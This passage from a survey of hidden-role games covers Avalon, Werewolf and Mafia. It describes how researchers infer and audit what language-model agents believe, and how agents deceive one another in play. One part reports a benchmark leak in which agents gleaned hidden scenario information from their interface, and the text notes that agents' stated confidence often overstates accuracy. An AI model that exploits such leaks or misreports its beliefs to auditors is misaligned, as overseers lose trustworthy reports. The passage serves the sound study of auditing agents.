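A random guess would pick the right patch 1.6% of the time, and the right patch or one next to it 12% of the time. Random guessing is easy to beat because it ignores that the two generals always start at least 17 steps apart and that a player can rule out any area already explored. A fairer baseline would use both facts. Still, the improvement after first contact suggests that the network extracts information about the general's location from its observations.

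Straka and colleagues say they haven't shown whether this head influences the agent's moves. The network might calculate the location elsewhere, or use this head for something related. A patch that receives 30% of the attention also doesn't necessarily have a 30% chance of containing the general, because attention isn't a probability. An auditor who wanted to know why Human.exe sent its army left could check its list of likely locations, but the stronger agent has no such list.

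## Avalon: inferring knowledge when goals are hidden too

Unlike in the games so far, players in the party game Avalon don't know who their partners and opponents are. A secret minority tries to sabotage the group's missions, and the rest have to work out who the saboteurs are.

In five-player Avalon, two players are saboteurs, and each knows who the other is. The other three are good, but only one of them, Merlin, knows who the saboteurs are. In each round, a player proposes a team of two or three, and everyone votes openly on the proposal. If a majority approves, the team members vote secretly for the mission to succeed or fail. Good players must vote for success, while saboteurs can vote either way. One fail vote is enough for the mission to fail. Everyone learns how many fail votes there were, but not who cast them.

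The saboteurs win if three missions fail or if the group rejects five proposals in a row. If three missions succeed, the good side wins unless the Assassin, one of the saboteurs, correctly guesses who Merlin is. Merlin therefore has to keep saboteurs off the missions without appearing to know too much.

A role determines both what a player wants and what that player knows. Someone who seems to know who the saboteurs are could be Merlin or a saboteur, and the two would use that knowledge for opposite purposes.

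### Weighing the possible saboteurs

Suppose E is an ordinary good player. The saboteurs are two of the other four players, so there are six possible pairs: A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D and C–D. A and B go on the first mission, which fails with one fail vote. This rules out C–D and leaves five pairs.

The rules don't determine how likely each pair is, because a saboteur may vote for a mission to succeed in order to gain trust. Suppose each saboteur on a mission votes to fail it with probability s, independently of the other. The chance of exactly one fail vote is then s if only one of A and B is a saboteur, and 2s(1 − s) if both are. All the pairs were equally likely at first, so E can get their probabilities by rescaling these numbers to add up to one across the pairs.

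| How often saboteurs vote to fail | A–B | Each of the other four pairs | A is a saboteur | C is a saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 18% | 64% | 36% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 70% | 13% | 22% | 57% | 43% |
| 100% | 0% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

If saboteurs always vote to fail, one fail vote means that exactly one of A and B is a saboteur. But A and C each have the same 50% chance of being a saboteur as before the mission.

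A successful mission is also evidence. If a saboteur sabotages 70% of the time, a success would reduce the chance that A is a saboteur from 50% to 30%, which is why a saboteur might let an early mission succeed.

### Working out who Merlin is

The Assassin knows who the saboteurs are and has to work out which good player, Merlin, also knows. Suppose A is the Assassin and B is the other saboteur, so C, D and E each have a one in three chance of being Merlin. When someone proposed a team that included B, D rejected it, while C and E approved. The Assassin expects Merlin to reject such a team 80% of the time and an ordinary good player to reject it 40% of the time.

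If D is Merlin, the probability of these three votes is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.288. If C is Merlin, it is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048, and the same is true for E. D is therefore Merlin with probability 75%.

Merlin could prevent this inference by rejecting such teams only 40% of the time, but more saboteurs would then get onto missions. Unlike a player in Hanabi or poker, Merlin wants some observers to learn from a vote and the Assassin to learn nothing from it.

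This one inference can decide the game for the Assassin. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes agents trained in one fixed role and rewarded only on whether their side won. Of the four roles tested, only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. The trained Assassin wrote very little during discussions and missions, so an auditor would have few stated beliefs to examine.

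### DeepRole

Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, extended the methods of the poker program DeepStack to five-player Avalon. Their program, DeepRole, keeps a probability for each of the 60 possible role assignments (ten pairs of saboteurs × three candidates for Merlin × two for the Assassin).

The 60 probabilities form a public belief state, as in ReBeL. Private knowledge narrows the assignments to 24 for an ordinary good player, three for a saboteur and two for Merlin, who doesn't know which saboteur is the Assassin.

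DeepRole updates the probabilities by combining Bayes' rule with logical elimination:

new probability of an assignment ∝ old probability × (0 if the public events rule it out, otherwise 1) × the probability of each player's actions under that assignment

The elimination step is necessary because DeepRole calculates each player's action probabilities separately. Suppose A and B go on a mission and it fails. If an assignment makes both of them good, each must have voted for success, so each vote has probability 1 and their product is also 1. But the mission could not have failed if both were good, so the elimination step sets the assignment's probability to zero.

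In Avalon, DeepRole has to deduce secret votes from the mission's result, a step poker programs don't need because every bet is public. If an assignment of roles puts only one saboteur on a failed team, that player must have cast the fail vote. The version of DeepRole without this deduction was the weakest in tests against other versions.

DeepRole chooses its actions with counterfactual regret minimization, the method ReBeL and DeepStack use. It searches only to the next team proposal, where one of 45 neural networks estimates the good side's chance of winning under each of the 60 assignments. Each network handles one combination of successful missions (0 to 2), failed missions (0 to 2) and proposals in the round (1 to 5). The guarantees from two-player poker don't apply to five players, so the evidence for DeepRole is empirical.

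Serrino and colleagues tested DeepRole in 2,189 games with people on the website ProAvalon. The humans could chat with each other and knew which players were programs, but DeepRole neither read nor wrote messages. The table shows how often the fifth player's side won, with standard errors.

| The other four players | Fifth player is DeepRole | Fifth player is human |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60.0% ± 5.5 | 48.1% ± 1.2 |
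| Copies of DeepRole | 46.9% ± 0.6 | 38.8% ± 1.3 |

DeepRole played only 80 games with four humans, and its 12-point lead among humans is about twice the standard error. The lead among copies of DeepRole is much more certain. The researchers could not measure how skilled the human players were.

When DeepRole played as a good player with four humans, its beliefs quickly approached the truth in games where three missions succeeded, but when three missions failed, it often had not identified the saboteurs. DeepRole had never trained on human games, so its model of the players came entirely from its own strategy, as with Ataraxos in Stratego. That model was evidently close enough to human play to be useful, though mission results narrow down the saboteurs however people play.

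### One vote, several explanations

Suppose D rejects a team of A and B before the first mission. D may be Merlin and know that A is a saboteur. D may be a saboteur who wants a partner on the team. Or D may be an ordinary good player who wants to go on the mission. This is an identification problem because several combinations of belief and goal lead to the same action.

An observer can still apply Bayes' rule, but has to apply it to beliefs and goals together:

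probability of a belief and goal ∝ prior probability of that combination × probability of the action given both

Avalon's rules make this manageable by excluding most combinations of goals and knowledge. For example, every saboteur knows their partner, and ordinary good players don't start out knowing who the saboteurs are. Few situations outside games have rules that narrow the possibilities this way.

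*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models behaviour as a goal combined with a "planner", the process that turns the goal into actions. It proves that, without such restrictions, any goal can explain any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. Someone who always helps the saboteurs might be a competent saboteur, or a player on the good side who reliably picks the worst action for that side. Watching more games wouldn't help, since both explanations predict the same actions.

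Choosing the simplest explanation may not solve this problem. A program for the player who gets everything backwards is barely longer than one for the competent saboteur, since it only has to reverse the goal and the planner. An explanation in which the player has no goal and just follows a fixed list of actions may be simpler than either. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about goals or rationality that they can't get from behaviour alone. Their argument about simplicity is only partly formal, because the length of an explanation depends on the programming language used.

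### Inferring beliefs and desires together

People make these inferences all the time. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) compares human judgements with Bayesian theory of mind, a model in which people see what is in their line of sight, update their beliefs sensibly and take efficient routes to what they want.

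In one of their animations, a student leaves his office to find lunch. He can see a Korean food truck nearby, but a building hides a second parking spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. A Mexican truck sometimes comes to campus too, but isn't there that day.

If the student liked Korean food best, he would have had no reason to walk on, and if he liked Lebanese food best, he would have stopped at the Lebanese truck. Most likely, he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building. An observer can infer both his desire and his false belief from his route, but only by considering the two together.

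The model gives each explanation this weight:

prior probability of the situation, beliefs and desires × probability of what the student sees × probability of his new belief given what he saw × probability of his action given that belief and his desires

Sixteen participants rated the student's beliefs and desires in 73 scenarios. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and the average ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

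| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian theory of mind | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Assumes the student knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Ignores the cost of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Uses only the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A model that did not allow for false beliefs was also worse at predicting desires. The movement rule predicted beliefs as well as the full model did, but it had separate weights fitted to each kind of rating, and its predictions fell mostly into two clusters.

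In a second experiment, 176 people saw a person's route but not the food carts, and had to work out where the carts were. The full model's predictions correlated at 0.91 with their answers, while the other three models' predictions correlated at between 0.46 and 0.63. An observer can therefore use someone's actions to learn about things only that person can see, as E does with votes in Avalon.

These correlations measure agreement with human observers, whose accuracy can't be checked because the animated student had no real beliefs.

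### When the assumptions fail

Bayesian theory of mind avoids the identification problem by assuming that people choose well most of the time. The model's student picks actions with probability proportional to e^(βv), where v is the value he expects from the action. With β = 2.5, the best fit in the first experiment, an action worth one unit more is about 12 times as likely. The student can therefore make occasional mistakes but can't consistently act against his own interests. Baker and colleagues left five scenarios out of the first experiment because no rational student would have behaved as the student in them did.

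Repeated mistakes are a bigger problem than occasional ones. Suppose an observer expects saboteurs to approve a team with their partner on it 80% of the time, and ordinary good players to approve it 40% of the time. One approval doubles the odds that a player is the partner of someone on the team, and five approvals multiply them by 32. But if the player approves every team to keep the game moving, the five votes come from the same habit, and a model that treats them as independent evidence will become overconfident.

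The model also needs a prior over goals, and it can't infer a goal that the prior leaves out. If the student went around the building because he wanted exercise, a model that considers only food would still infer something about his lunch preferences. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* notes that the evidence for the model comes from settings with few possible beliefs and desires.

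The student also isn't trying to influence anyone watching him, whereas Merlin and the saboteurs in Avalon choose their votes partly for the impression they make. Baker and colleagues leave beliefs about other people's beliefs to future versions of their model. They also suggest that people may overestimate how rational others are, so a model that closely matches human judgements could repeat the same error.

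### Adding a language model

DeepRole ignored everything people said, though accusations and defences are a large part of Avalon. Language models can read the discussion, but earlier ones often struggled with the logic. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five players and two saboteurs. A mission by Alice and Bob has failed, and so has one by Carol and Dave, so there must be one saboteur on each team and Eve must be innocent. Two smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, failed to work this out.

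The researchers' own agent, GRAIL, leaves the logic to a separate program. It plays a six-player version with two saboteurs and no Merlin, and only on the good side. Its estimate of who the saboteurs are has three parts:

1. A neural network trained on more than 100,000 human games estimates each player's chance of being a saboteur from the teams, votes and mission results.
2. A language model reads the chat and judges whether the current suspicion of each player should be higher, lower or the same. GRAIL turns this into a small adjustment, which can grow as the game goes on.
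3. A calculation called belief propagation combines these estimates with the rule that exactly two players are saboteurs.

GRAIL always approves the first team. It approves any other team only if every member seems more likely to be good than not. The language model also writes GRAIL's messages.

For each player, GRAIL compares the most likely complete assignment in which they are a saboteur with the most likely one in which they are good, so its final numbers aren't ordinary probabilities. In the 70% row of the first table, the most likely pair with A and the most likely pair without A each have a probability of 22%, so an exact version of this method would rate A at 50%. An auditor who wanted calibrated beliefs would need to add up all the pairs that include A, which gives 57%.

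Rahimirad and colleagues tested teams of four identical good agents against four kinds of saboteurs, with 20 games for each pairing. GRAIL, using GPT-4.1, won 75% of its games, and DeepSeek-R1 won 71%. ReCon, an earlier method that prompts a language model in several steps, won 43%, and o4-mini won 40%. GRAIL won only three more of its 80 games than DeepSeek-R1 did, but it generated less than a tenth as much text. All these language models are now well behind the strongest available.

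In the human study, three agents and one person played against two human saboteurs. The people were novices and didn't know that any of the players were programs. The good side won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL and 4 of 15 with o4-mini. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). The researchers didn't use DeepSeek-R1, the closest competitor in the earlier tests, because its online service was slow and unreliable.

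GRAIL was less confident about human saboteurs than about AI ones, and the chat helped it more with the human ones. The researchers take this as a sign that people were better at deceiving it.

The experiments also produced a practical case of the identification problem. Good agents based on the largest Llama 3.1 model won less often than those based on a medium-sized one. In the chat logs, the agents based on the largest model gave in when saboteurs asked to join a team. From the votes alone, an observer might conclude that such an agent trusted the saboteurs or was one of them. An auditor can read the agent's assigned role in its prompt, but the agent may not play to win in that role.

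*CSP4SDG* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model mainly to translate the discussion into statements that a program can score. The program first removes every role assignment that the game's events rule out. It then scores each remaining assignment by how well it fits the evidence. The program multiplies the score by a large number for each firm claim that matches the assignment, such as "I am Percival" (a good role with a clue to Merlin's identity), and adds small amounts for weaker evidence such as votes.

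They tested it on records of six-player human games with special roles. The table shows the share of exact roles each method identified in games where the good players didn't lie about their roles.

| Point of view | Scoring program | Language model alone | Language model given the program's results | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public information only | 34% | 14% | 19% | 27% |
| Merlin | 65% | 20% | 42% | 40% |
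| Percival | 76% | 16% | 48% | 40% |
| Assassin | 61% | 13% | 44% | 58% |

The language model did worse than chance from every point of view, so it was a weak comparison. The program's results depended heavily on private knowledge. It barely beat chance from the Assassin's point of view, so it inferred little about which good player was Merlin.

One likely reason is how the program treats claims. When a player says "I am Percival," the program raises the score of every assignment in which the speaker is Percival, without accounting for how often a saboteur would say the same thing. If Percival and a saboteur are equally likely to make the claim, then by Bayes' rule it shouldn't change the odds between those two roles.

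## Werewolf: an outside estimate to compare with what AI agents do

The programs in the earlier games estimated hidden facts to play better. An auditor can keep the same kind of estimate for every player and compare it with what that player does. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to language-model agents in Werewolf, which, like Avalon, pits a secret minority against everyone else.

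In their version, three of the nine players are werewolves, who know one another and try to kill someone each night. The good side has a seer, a witch, a hunter and three villagers with no special powers. The seer secretly checks one player a night. The witch learns whom the werewolves have attacked and can save that player or poison another. The hunter can sometimes shoot someone when dying. During the day, the survivors speak in turn and vote on whom to expel. The good side wins when no werewolves are left, and the werewolves win when there are as many of them as good players.

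A game's result is poor evidence of how well one agent reasoned, because it also depends on how teammates and opponents play. Gao and colleagues therefore added an external belief layer, a separate program that works out role probabilities from each player's point of view and records every change. Earlier systems used similar programs to improve play. In *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave the logical analysis to a separate module and left the language to the language model. Rahimirad and colleagues divided the work similarly in Avalon.

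### Keeping the roles secret

Suppose an agent playing a villager votes to expel a werewolf, though the belief layer gave only a 20% chance that this player was one. The agent may have noticed something in the discussion or made a lucky guess. But if it could access the list of roles, it may have just read the answer there, and comparing its actions with an estimate would be pointless.

Gao and colleagues keep the true roles inside the game engine. Before each decision, a program collects the public events, the player's own private observations and the legal moves, and sends only these to the model as plain data. Another program extracts the chosen action from the reply, removes text that would reveal a role or the model's private reasoning, and checks that the move is legal. If it isn't, the system substitutes a safe legal move where it can. This happened in 28 of 11,724 decisions in one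 set of 200 games.

The belief layer updates each player's estimate using only what that player could see. If it used the true roles during the game, every honest mistake would look as if the agent had ignored an obvious suspect. The evaluators bring in the true roles after the game.

Leaks can be hard to anticipate. *CausalGame* (2026), a benchmark in which agents investigate how a simulated world works, had a leak in the agents' interface. Its developers noticed it because some agents' reports were suspiciously well informed. One agent had worked out a hidden trap from the name of a data field. Across the 13 affected models, between 20% and 62% of final reports repeated the hidden name of the scenario.

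Isolation also affects how capable the agents appear. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) found that language models did better in social simulations when one model could see everything than when each participant had private information. A Werewolf game written by a single model playing all nine parts would therefore be a poor guide to how separate agents behave.

### From events to probabilities

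The belief layer works from a log of events such as votes, deaths, role claims and the seer's checks. For each event, it changes the log-odds that a player has a particular role:

change in log-odds = evidence weight × direction × credibility of the source

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The evidence weight depends on the kind of event, and the direction shows whether the event counts for or against the role. Credibility is how much this observer trusts the person who made the claim.

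For example, a villager at the start of the game faces eight other players, three of them werewolves, so each has a 3/8 chance of being one. Someone then accuses E. Suppose an accusation has a weight of 1.2, the direction is 1, and the villager gives the accuser a credibility of 0.5. E's log-odds rise by 1.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.6, from −0.51 to 0.09, which is a probability of about 52%. If the villager gave the accuser a credibility of 0.2, the log-odds would rise by 0.24 and the new probability would be about 43%.

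Adding 0.6 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which is the same as applying Bayes' rule with a player model in which people are about 1.8 times as likely to make the accusation if E is a werewolf as if E is not. Gao and colleagues set the weights by hand instead of deriving them from a player model. They describe the method as a heuristic inspired by Bayes' rule, with no guarantee that the probabilities are calibrated.

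The result can differ from an exact posterior even if each weight is reasonable. When E's probability rises to 52%, the other seven players' probabilities should fall from 37.5% to an average of 35.4%, because there are still exactly three werewolves. The formula changes one player's probability at a time, so it doesn't enforce this total. The program that Xu and colleagues built for Avalon and Mafia avoids the problem by scoring complete role assignments. Counting copied accusations as separate evidence would also make the estimate overconfident, as with the habitual votes in Avalon.

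Werewolves know who their teammates are and have little reason to accuse them, so an accusation from a known werewolf should usually make the target look more innocent. The formula can produce that result only if its credibility factor can be negative, because any positive value, however small, makes the accusation increase suspicion.

Language models have a similar weakness. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 configurations of openly available models on 1,224 messages in which one Werewolf player suspected or accused another. The models took the part of a good player and reported how each message changed their suspicion of the target, from −3 (much less suspicious) to +3 (much more). When the speaker was a werewolf whom the model trusted, suspicion rose by an average of 0.96. When the model already distrusted the werewolf, suspicion still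 rose by an average of 0.14. In that case, it fell only among the largest models, those with at least 30 billion parameters, by 0.12.

Fixed weights let an auditor trace every change to an event and three numbers, and dispute any of them. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), a language model instead updates the belief store of agents playing Among Us. It reads the recent events, adjusts each player's suspicion score by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds a note. This method can respond to subtleties that a rule would miss, but the auditor has to trust a second model's judgement.

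### Comparing actions with the estimate

At each key decision, Gao and colleagues compare the belief layer's top suspect with the player the agent targets. They propose sorting the mismatches into three types.

| Type of deviation | Example |
|---|---|
| Harmful | A villager ignores a strong suspect for no clear reason and votes for someone on the good side |
| Justified | The estimate hardly separates the suspects, and the agent relies on a contradiction it noticed in the discussion |
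| Strategic | A werewolf votes against a teammate to look innocent |

The researchers have not tested this sorting at scale. They don't report how many deviations fall into each type or whether two reviewers would classify the same vote the same way. A reviewer who knows the true roles could also easily call every deviation that removed a good player harmful, which would be the same hindsight error as blaming a poker player for a reasonable call that lost.

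The strategic example also shows that agreement between a player's vote and its top suspect has to be interpreted differently for each side. A werewolf knows its teammates, so they are at the top of its list of suspected werewolves. The system therefore records a match when the werewolf votes against a teammate and a deviation when the werewolf votes against a villager, as werewolves usually want to.

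Voting for the top suspect isn't always good play, even for the good side. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) added a Jester, who wins only if the other players vote to expel them. In games between copies of GPT-4.1, the good side won all 11 games without a Jester but only 35% of games with one (95% interval 19% to 54%). The Jester deliberately attracts suspicion, so a player who always votes for the most suspicious person is easy to exploit.

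An exact match is also a crude standard when the suspects are close together. Suppose the estimate gives three players probabilities of 40%, 38% and 10%. A vote for the second and a vote for the third both count as deviations, though the first of these costs almost nothing. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measure how much is at stake:

belief–action gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the chosen action

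Both values are averages over what the agent is estimated to believe. If a vote is worth the probability that its target is a werewolf, the gap is 0.02 for the second player and 0.30 for the third. Okcu and colleagues used the measure on a model finding its way through a small maze, estimating its beliefs from its internal activity and its values from its choices. They caution that a large gap doesn't by itself identify the cause of a failure.

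In Werewolf, a gap between the belief layer's estimate and the agent's action might not mean that the agent acted against its own belief. The belief layer uses a log of structured events, while the agent reads the whole discussion and may have reached a different conclusion. An auditor can use a mismatch to decide where to look, but needs other evidence, such as the agent's answer when asked, to find out what the agent believed.

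### What happened in 1,080 games

The belief layer can run in the background, unseen by the agents, or the system can include its main suspects and role probabilities in their prompts. Gao and colleagues compared these arrangements in 1,080 games, all with one model, which DeepSeek offered as deepseek-chat. The table shows the main groups. The last two columns combine all the decisions for which the belief layer had a recommendation, including some night actions.

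| Who saw the estimates | Games | Good side won | Top suspect was a werewolf | Action matched top suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% ± 5.6 | not reported | not reported |
| Everyone | 200 | 39.0% ± 6.8 | 68.6% | 20.7% |
| Good side only | 150 | 25.3% ± 7.0 | 49.3% | 37.0% |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% ± 7.4 | 89.9% | 9.2% |
| Everyone (repeat under heavier load) | 100 | 30.0% ± 9.0 | 70.6% | 28.4% |

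The first two groups used the same 200 random seeds, so the researchers could compare the games in pairs. With the estimates, the good side won 58 games that it had lost without them, and lost 21 that it had won. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001).

The witch also made fewer serious mistakes. Without the estimates, she used her poison in 29 games and killed a good player in 22 of them (76%). That is no better than choosing at random, since five of the eight other players are on her side at the start. With the estimates, she used it in 11 games and killed a good player in 4. She poisoned a werewolf seven times in each group, so she improved by avoiding bad poisonings, not by finding more werewolves. The numbers are small (p = 0.03), and even if each of the 18 avoided mistakes had turned a loss into a win, that would account for less than half of the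 37 extra wins.

### Why the good side won more often

The good side did better when only the werewolves saw the estimates than when only its own players did. We would expect the opposite if the good side gained because its players used the estimates to find werewolves, which is the obvious explanation. The difference between those two groups could easily be chance, and so could the good side's small gain when only its own players saw the estimates, compared with games where nobody did. The 11-point rise in the werewolves-only games is harder to attribute to chance.

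The extra text may have made the werewolves play worse. They learn nothing new from a list of suspected werewolves, and it might distract them or lead them to mention things that a villager wouldn't know. Gao and colleagues consider the cause of the improvement unresolved and suggest giving werewolves an estimate of who holds the special roles instead.

The 68.6% hit rate also makes the estimates look much more informative than they were, because it includes the werewolves, who already know their teammates. When only the good side received estimates, the top suspect was a werewolf 49.3% of the time, compared with about 37.5% for a random choice among eight other players. That baseline is too low after the first death, when a good player has seven others to choose from, three of them werewolves, and a random choice is right 43% of the time. On average, the belief layer rated true werewolves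 only 4.3 percentage points more likely to be werewolves than it rated good players.

The accuracy score for the games where everyone saw the estimates needs the same caution. The average Brier score was 0.160. This is the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. If it measures answers to "is this player a werewolf?", a villager who gives each of the eight other players a probability of 3/8 would score 0.234, and a werewolf who knows the answer would score 0. An equal mix of the two would average 0.117, even if nobody had inferred anything from behaviour.

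Weak inference by the good side is not unusual for language models. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models in 22 social games. In most of the hidden-role games, the smallest models were not reliably better than chance at voting for hidden opponents. Those small models and the one Gao and colleagues used are much weaker than today's best.

### Low agreement, and an attempt to raise it

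In the games where everyone saw the estimates, only about 21% of actions matched the top suspect. Like the hit rate, this figure combines good players and werewolves, who differ greatly. The match rate was 37% when only good players saw the estimates and 9% when only werewolves did, as one would expect if werewolves rarely vote against their teammates. Gao and colleagues also note that an agent can use an estimate without choosing the top suspect, for instance by ruling out the least likely suspects or speaking more cautiously. They give no match rate for agents that couldn't see the estimates, so it is unclear whether seeing the estimates changed how often agents chose the top suspect.

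The researchers then tried to make agents follow the estimates more closely. They compared a prompt that encouraged agents to follow confident estimates with one that pushed harder for agreement, using 80 games for each. With the stronger prompt, the match rate rose from 25% to 28%. The good side's win rate fell from 41.2% to 36.2%, a difference well within chance. The change in match rate was smaller than the difference between the two runs in the table where everyone saw the estimates (20.7% and 28.4%), although agents in those runs had the same instructions.

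Gao and colleagues think the stronger prompt failed because the probabilities were often nearly equal. If the top three suspects are at 40%, 39% and 38%, ordering an agent to vote for the first adds confidence that the evidence doesn't support. They recommend giving an estimate more influence only when one suspect clearly stands out. They also recommend collecting problem cases from whole batches of games, since a single game is too noisy to learn from, and having people review any change to the prompts or rules.

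A language model may also fail to make good use of an estimate that is confident and correct. Xu and colleagues tested this with records of Mafia, a close relative of Werewolf. Their program identified every role correctly when it worked from the point of view of the mafia members, who know one another. A language model given the program's results still put only 89% of its probability on the correct roles, compared with 59% without them.

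Two missing comparisons would help explain the higher win rate. The agents that saw no estimates still had a prompt designed around estimates, with the probabilities removed. That prompt may have made them play worse than an ordinary one, which would exaggerate the benefit of the estimates. Gao and colleagues propose testing some agents with a prompt that never mentions beliefs, and others with the usual prompt but shuffled probabilities. If shuffled probabilities helped the good side just as much, the benefit could not come from the information in the estimates.

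*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) used a similar control to study how stored memories affect which news outlets AI agents cite. Alongside memories about politics and trust in the media, it tested an irrelevant memory about a houseplant. Across six models, the houseplant memory had no detectable effect on any of the five outcomes, while several of the relevant memories changed the citations. Two individual models seemed to respond to the houseplant memory, but with so many comparisons this could be chance.

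## Mafia and a hidden-king chess variant: asking agents what they believe

When an agent's vote doesn't fit an outside estimate, an auditor can ask the agent what it believed. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) gives an example of a vote that is hard to interpret on its own. In the paper's four-player version of Mafia, the detective, Diana, announces that she has investigated Bob and that he is the mafioso. Alice, played by Claude Sonnet 4, replies that Diana's certainty is compelling and that she is leaning toward believing her. Alice then votes to arrest Diana, and the mafia wins.

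Costa and Vicente use the results of 14,000 games to estimate how well each model detects the mafioso, without asking the players what they believe. Their method counts Alice's vote as a failure to detect the mafioso, although Alice may have believed Diana and voted against her anyway.

### Questioning a copy of each agent

Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026), in *MafiaScope*, question the players in private during the game. Seven language-model agents play Mafia. After each public message, the system does the following for every living agent:

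1. It copies the agent's context, which contains its instructions and everything it has seen of the game.
2. It adds a question to the copy and records the answer.
3. It continues the game from the original context, which contains neither the question nor the answer.

The system asks each agent for every player's role, with a confidence from 0 to 100. Other questions cover the agent's ranking of suspects, its planned action, and which players trust or suspect it. The system scores the role answers against the true roles. The game has no record of who actually suspects whom, so the system compares the second-order answers, about who trusts or suspects the agent, with what the other agents report at the same moment.

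### Answers and votes

The main results come from 30 games in Russian with a DeepSeek model, in which answers became more definite as evidence came in. During the introductions, players outside the Mafia answered "unknown" to 91.6% of questions about roles and identified 1.5% of the Mafia members they were asked about. By the second round, which 20 of the games reached, they identified 62.5%.

The rankings also predicted votes well. In 176 of 204 cases (86%), a player outside the Mafia voted for the top suspect in its last ranking, compared with 23.5% expected from random voting. In the Werewolf games of Gao and colleagues, the good side's actions matched the outside estimate only 37% of the time. An agent's own answer seems to be a much better guide to its vote than an outside estimate, although the two figures cover different games and kinds of action.

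This doesn't mean that the stated suspicion caused the vote. Asking an agent to rank suspects is almost the same as asking it whom to expel, and the agent answers both questions from nearly the same transcript. An agent that has just accused someone in public will probably name that person in both answers.

An auditor can use the 28 mismatches as a short list of votes to examine. In one game, an agent called Gray reported that Logan was Mafia and Bailey was a villager, then voted for Bailey. To explore such decisions, Karpov and colleagues returned to saved points in the games and replaced the voter's whole message with alternatives, which could also change the vote. They tried 20 versions at each of eight votes against innocent players. The villagers won 3 of 60 games when the voter had correctly named a Mafia member beforehand, and 6 of 100 when it had not. Because each version was played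 out only once, these replays can't separate the effect of a message from luck.

### What a stated confidence of 90% was worth

Agents gave 722 role answers with at least 80% confidence, averaging 89.6%, but only 61.4% of these answers were right. In a second set of games with DeepSeek models, such answers averaged 85.6% confidence and 57.7% accuracy, and with GPT-4o-mini they averaged 86.5% and 49.0%. The sample is less informative than its size suggests because an agent can repeat the same mistake after every message. Still, an auditor shouldn't read a stated confidence of 90% as a 90% chance of being right, even if it predicts the agent's vote.

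Overconfidence also appears when two models debate. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, detect it using the fact that only one side can win. If both sides put their chances at 70%, at least one is overconfident, regardless of who wins.

Comparing an agent's stated beliefs with the true roles can show that it was overconfident on average, but an auditor needs a reconstructed belief to see how it misread the evidence. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain calculated two reconstructed beliefs for each of 1,084 beliefs that Llama-3.1-70B stated in two-player poker. One used only the cards, and the other also used the opponent's actions. The model's answers were closer to the card-only version, which suggests that it gave too little weight to the betting, though the difference was only 0.014 on a distance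 scale from 0 to 1.

### Believing that others are suspicious

Karpov and colleagues compared 5,301 answers about what the other player believed with that player's own report at the same moment. Agents predicted 1,105 times that the other player suspected them, but the other player reported suspicion only 420 times, a ratio of 2.63 (95% interval 2.15 to 3.25).

The method of comparison may account for some of this. A report counts as suspicion only if the other player labels the agent Mafia with at least 50% confidence, so a mildly suspicious player who answers "unknown" doesn't count. The comparison also includes Mafia members, who know that the villagers are innocent. A Mafia member may publicly accuse a villager but privately label them "villager". The accused villager may reasonably expect to be under suspicion, but the comparison counts this as a false prediction.

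### Did the questions change the game?

To check whether questioning affected play, Karpov and colleagues ran 120 games with it and 120 without. The Mafia won 84 games with questioning and 89 without. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.565), but the 95% interval runs from 15 percentage points fewer Mafia wins with questioning to 7 more, so the win rates alone can't exclude a moderate effect. The design is better evidence that questioning didn't affect play, because it keeps the questions out of the context that produces the moves. The researchers searched 113,794 messages in the agents' saved contexts and found no trace of the questions.

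The answers were less stable. The researchers asked for the top suspect five times at each of nine saved points in the games, which gives ten pairs of answers to compare per point.

| Stage of the game | Saved points | Pairs that named different suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Introductions | 4 | 30 of 40 |
| Night | 2 | 12 of 20 |
| Discussion | 1 | 0 of 10 |
| Voting | 2 | 0 of 20 |
| All | 9 | 42 of 90 (46.7%) |

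The overall figure depends heavily on which points the researchers chose. During introductions there is almost no evidence, and the 75% disagreement in the table is close to the 83% expected from two random choices among six other players. The answers always agreed at the two voting points, where an auditor would most want to know what an agent believed, but two points are too few to show that this is typical.

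An agent's top suspect may also change while its beliefs stay the same. If the agent considers all six players about equally suspicious, it may name a different one each time an auditor asks. The auditor can detect this by repeatedly asking for a probability for each player.

### Regent Chess

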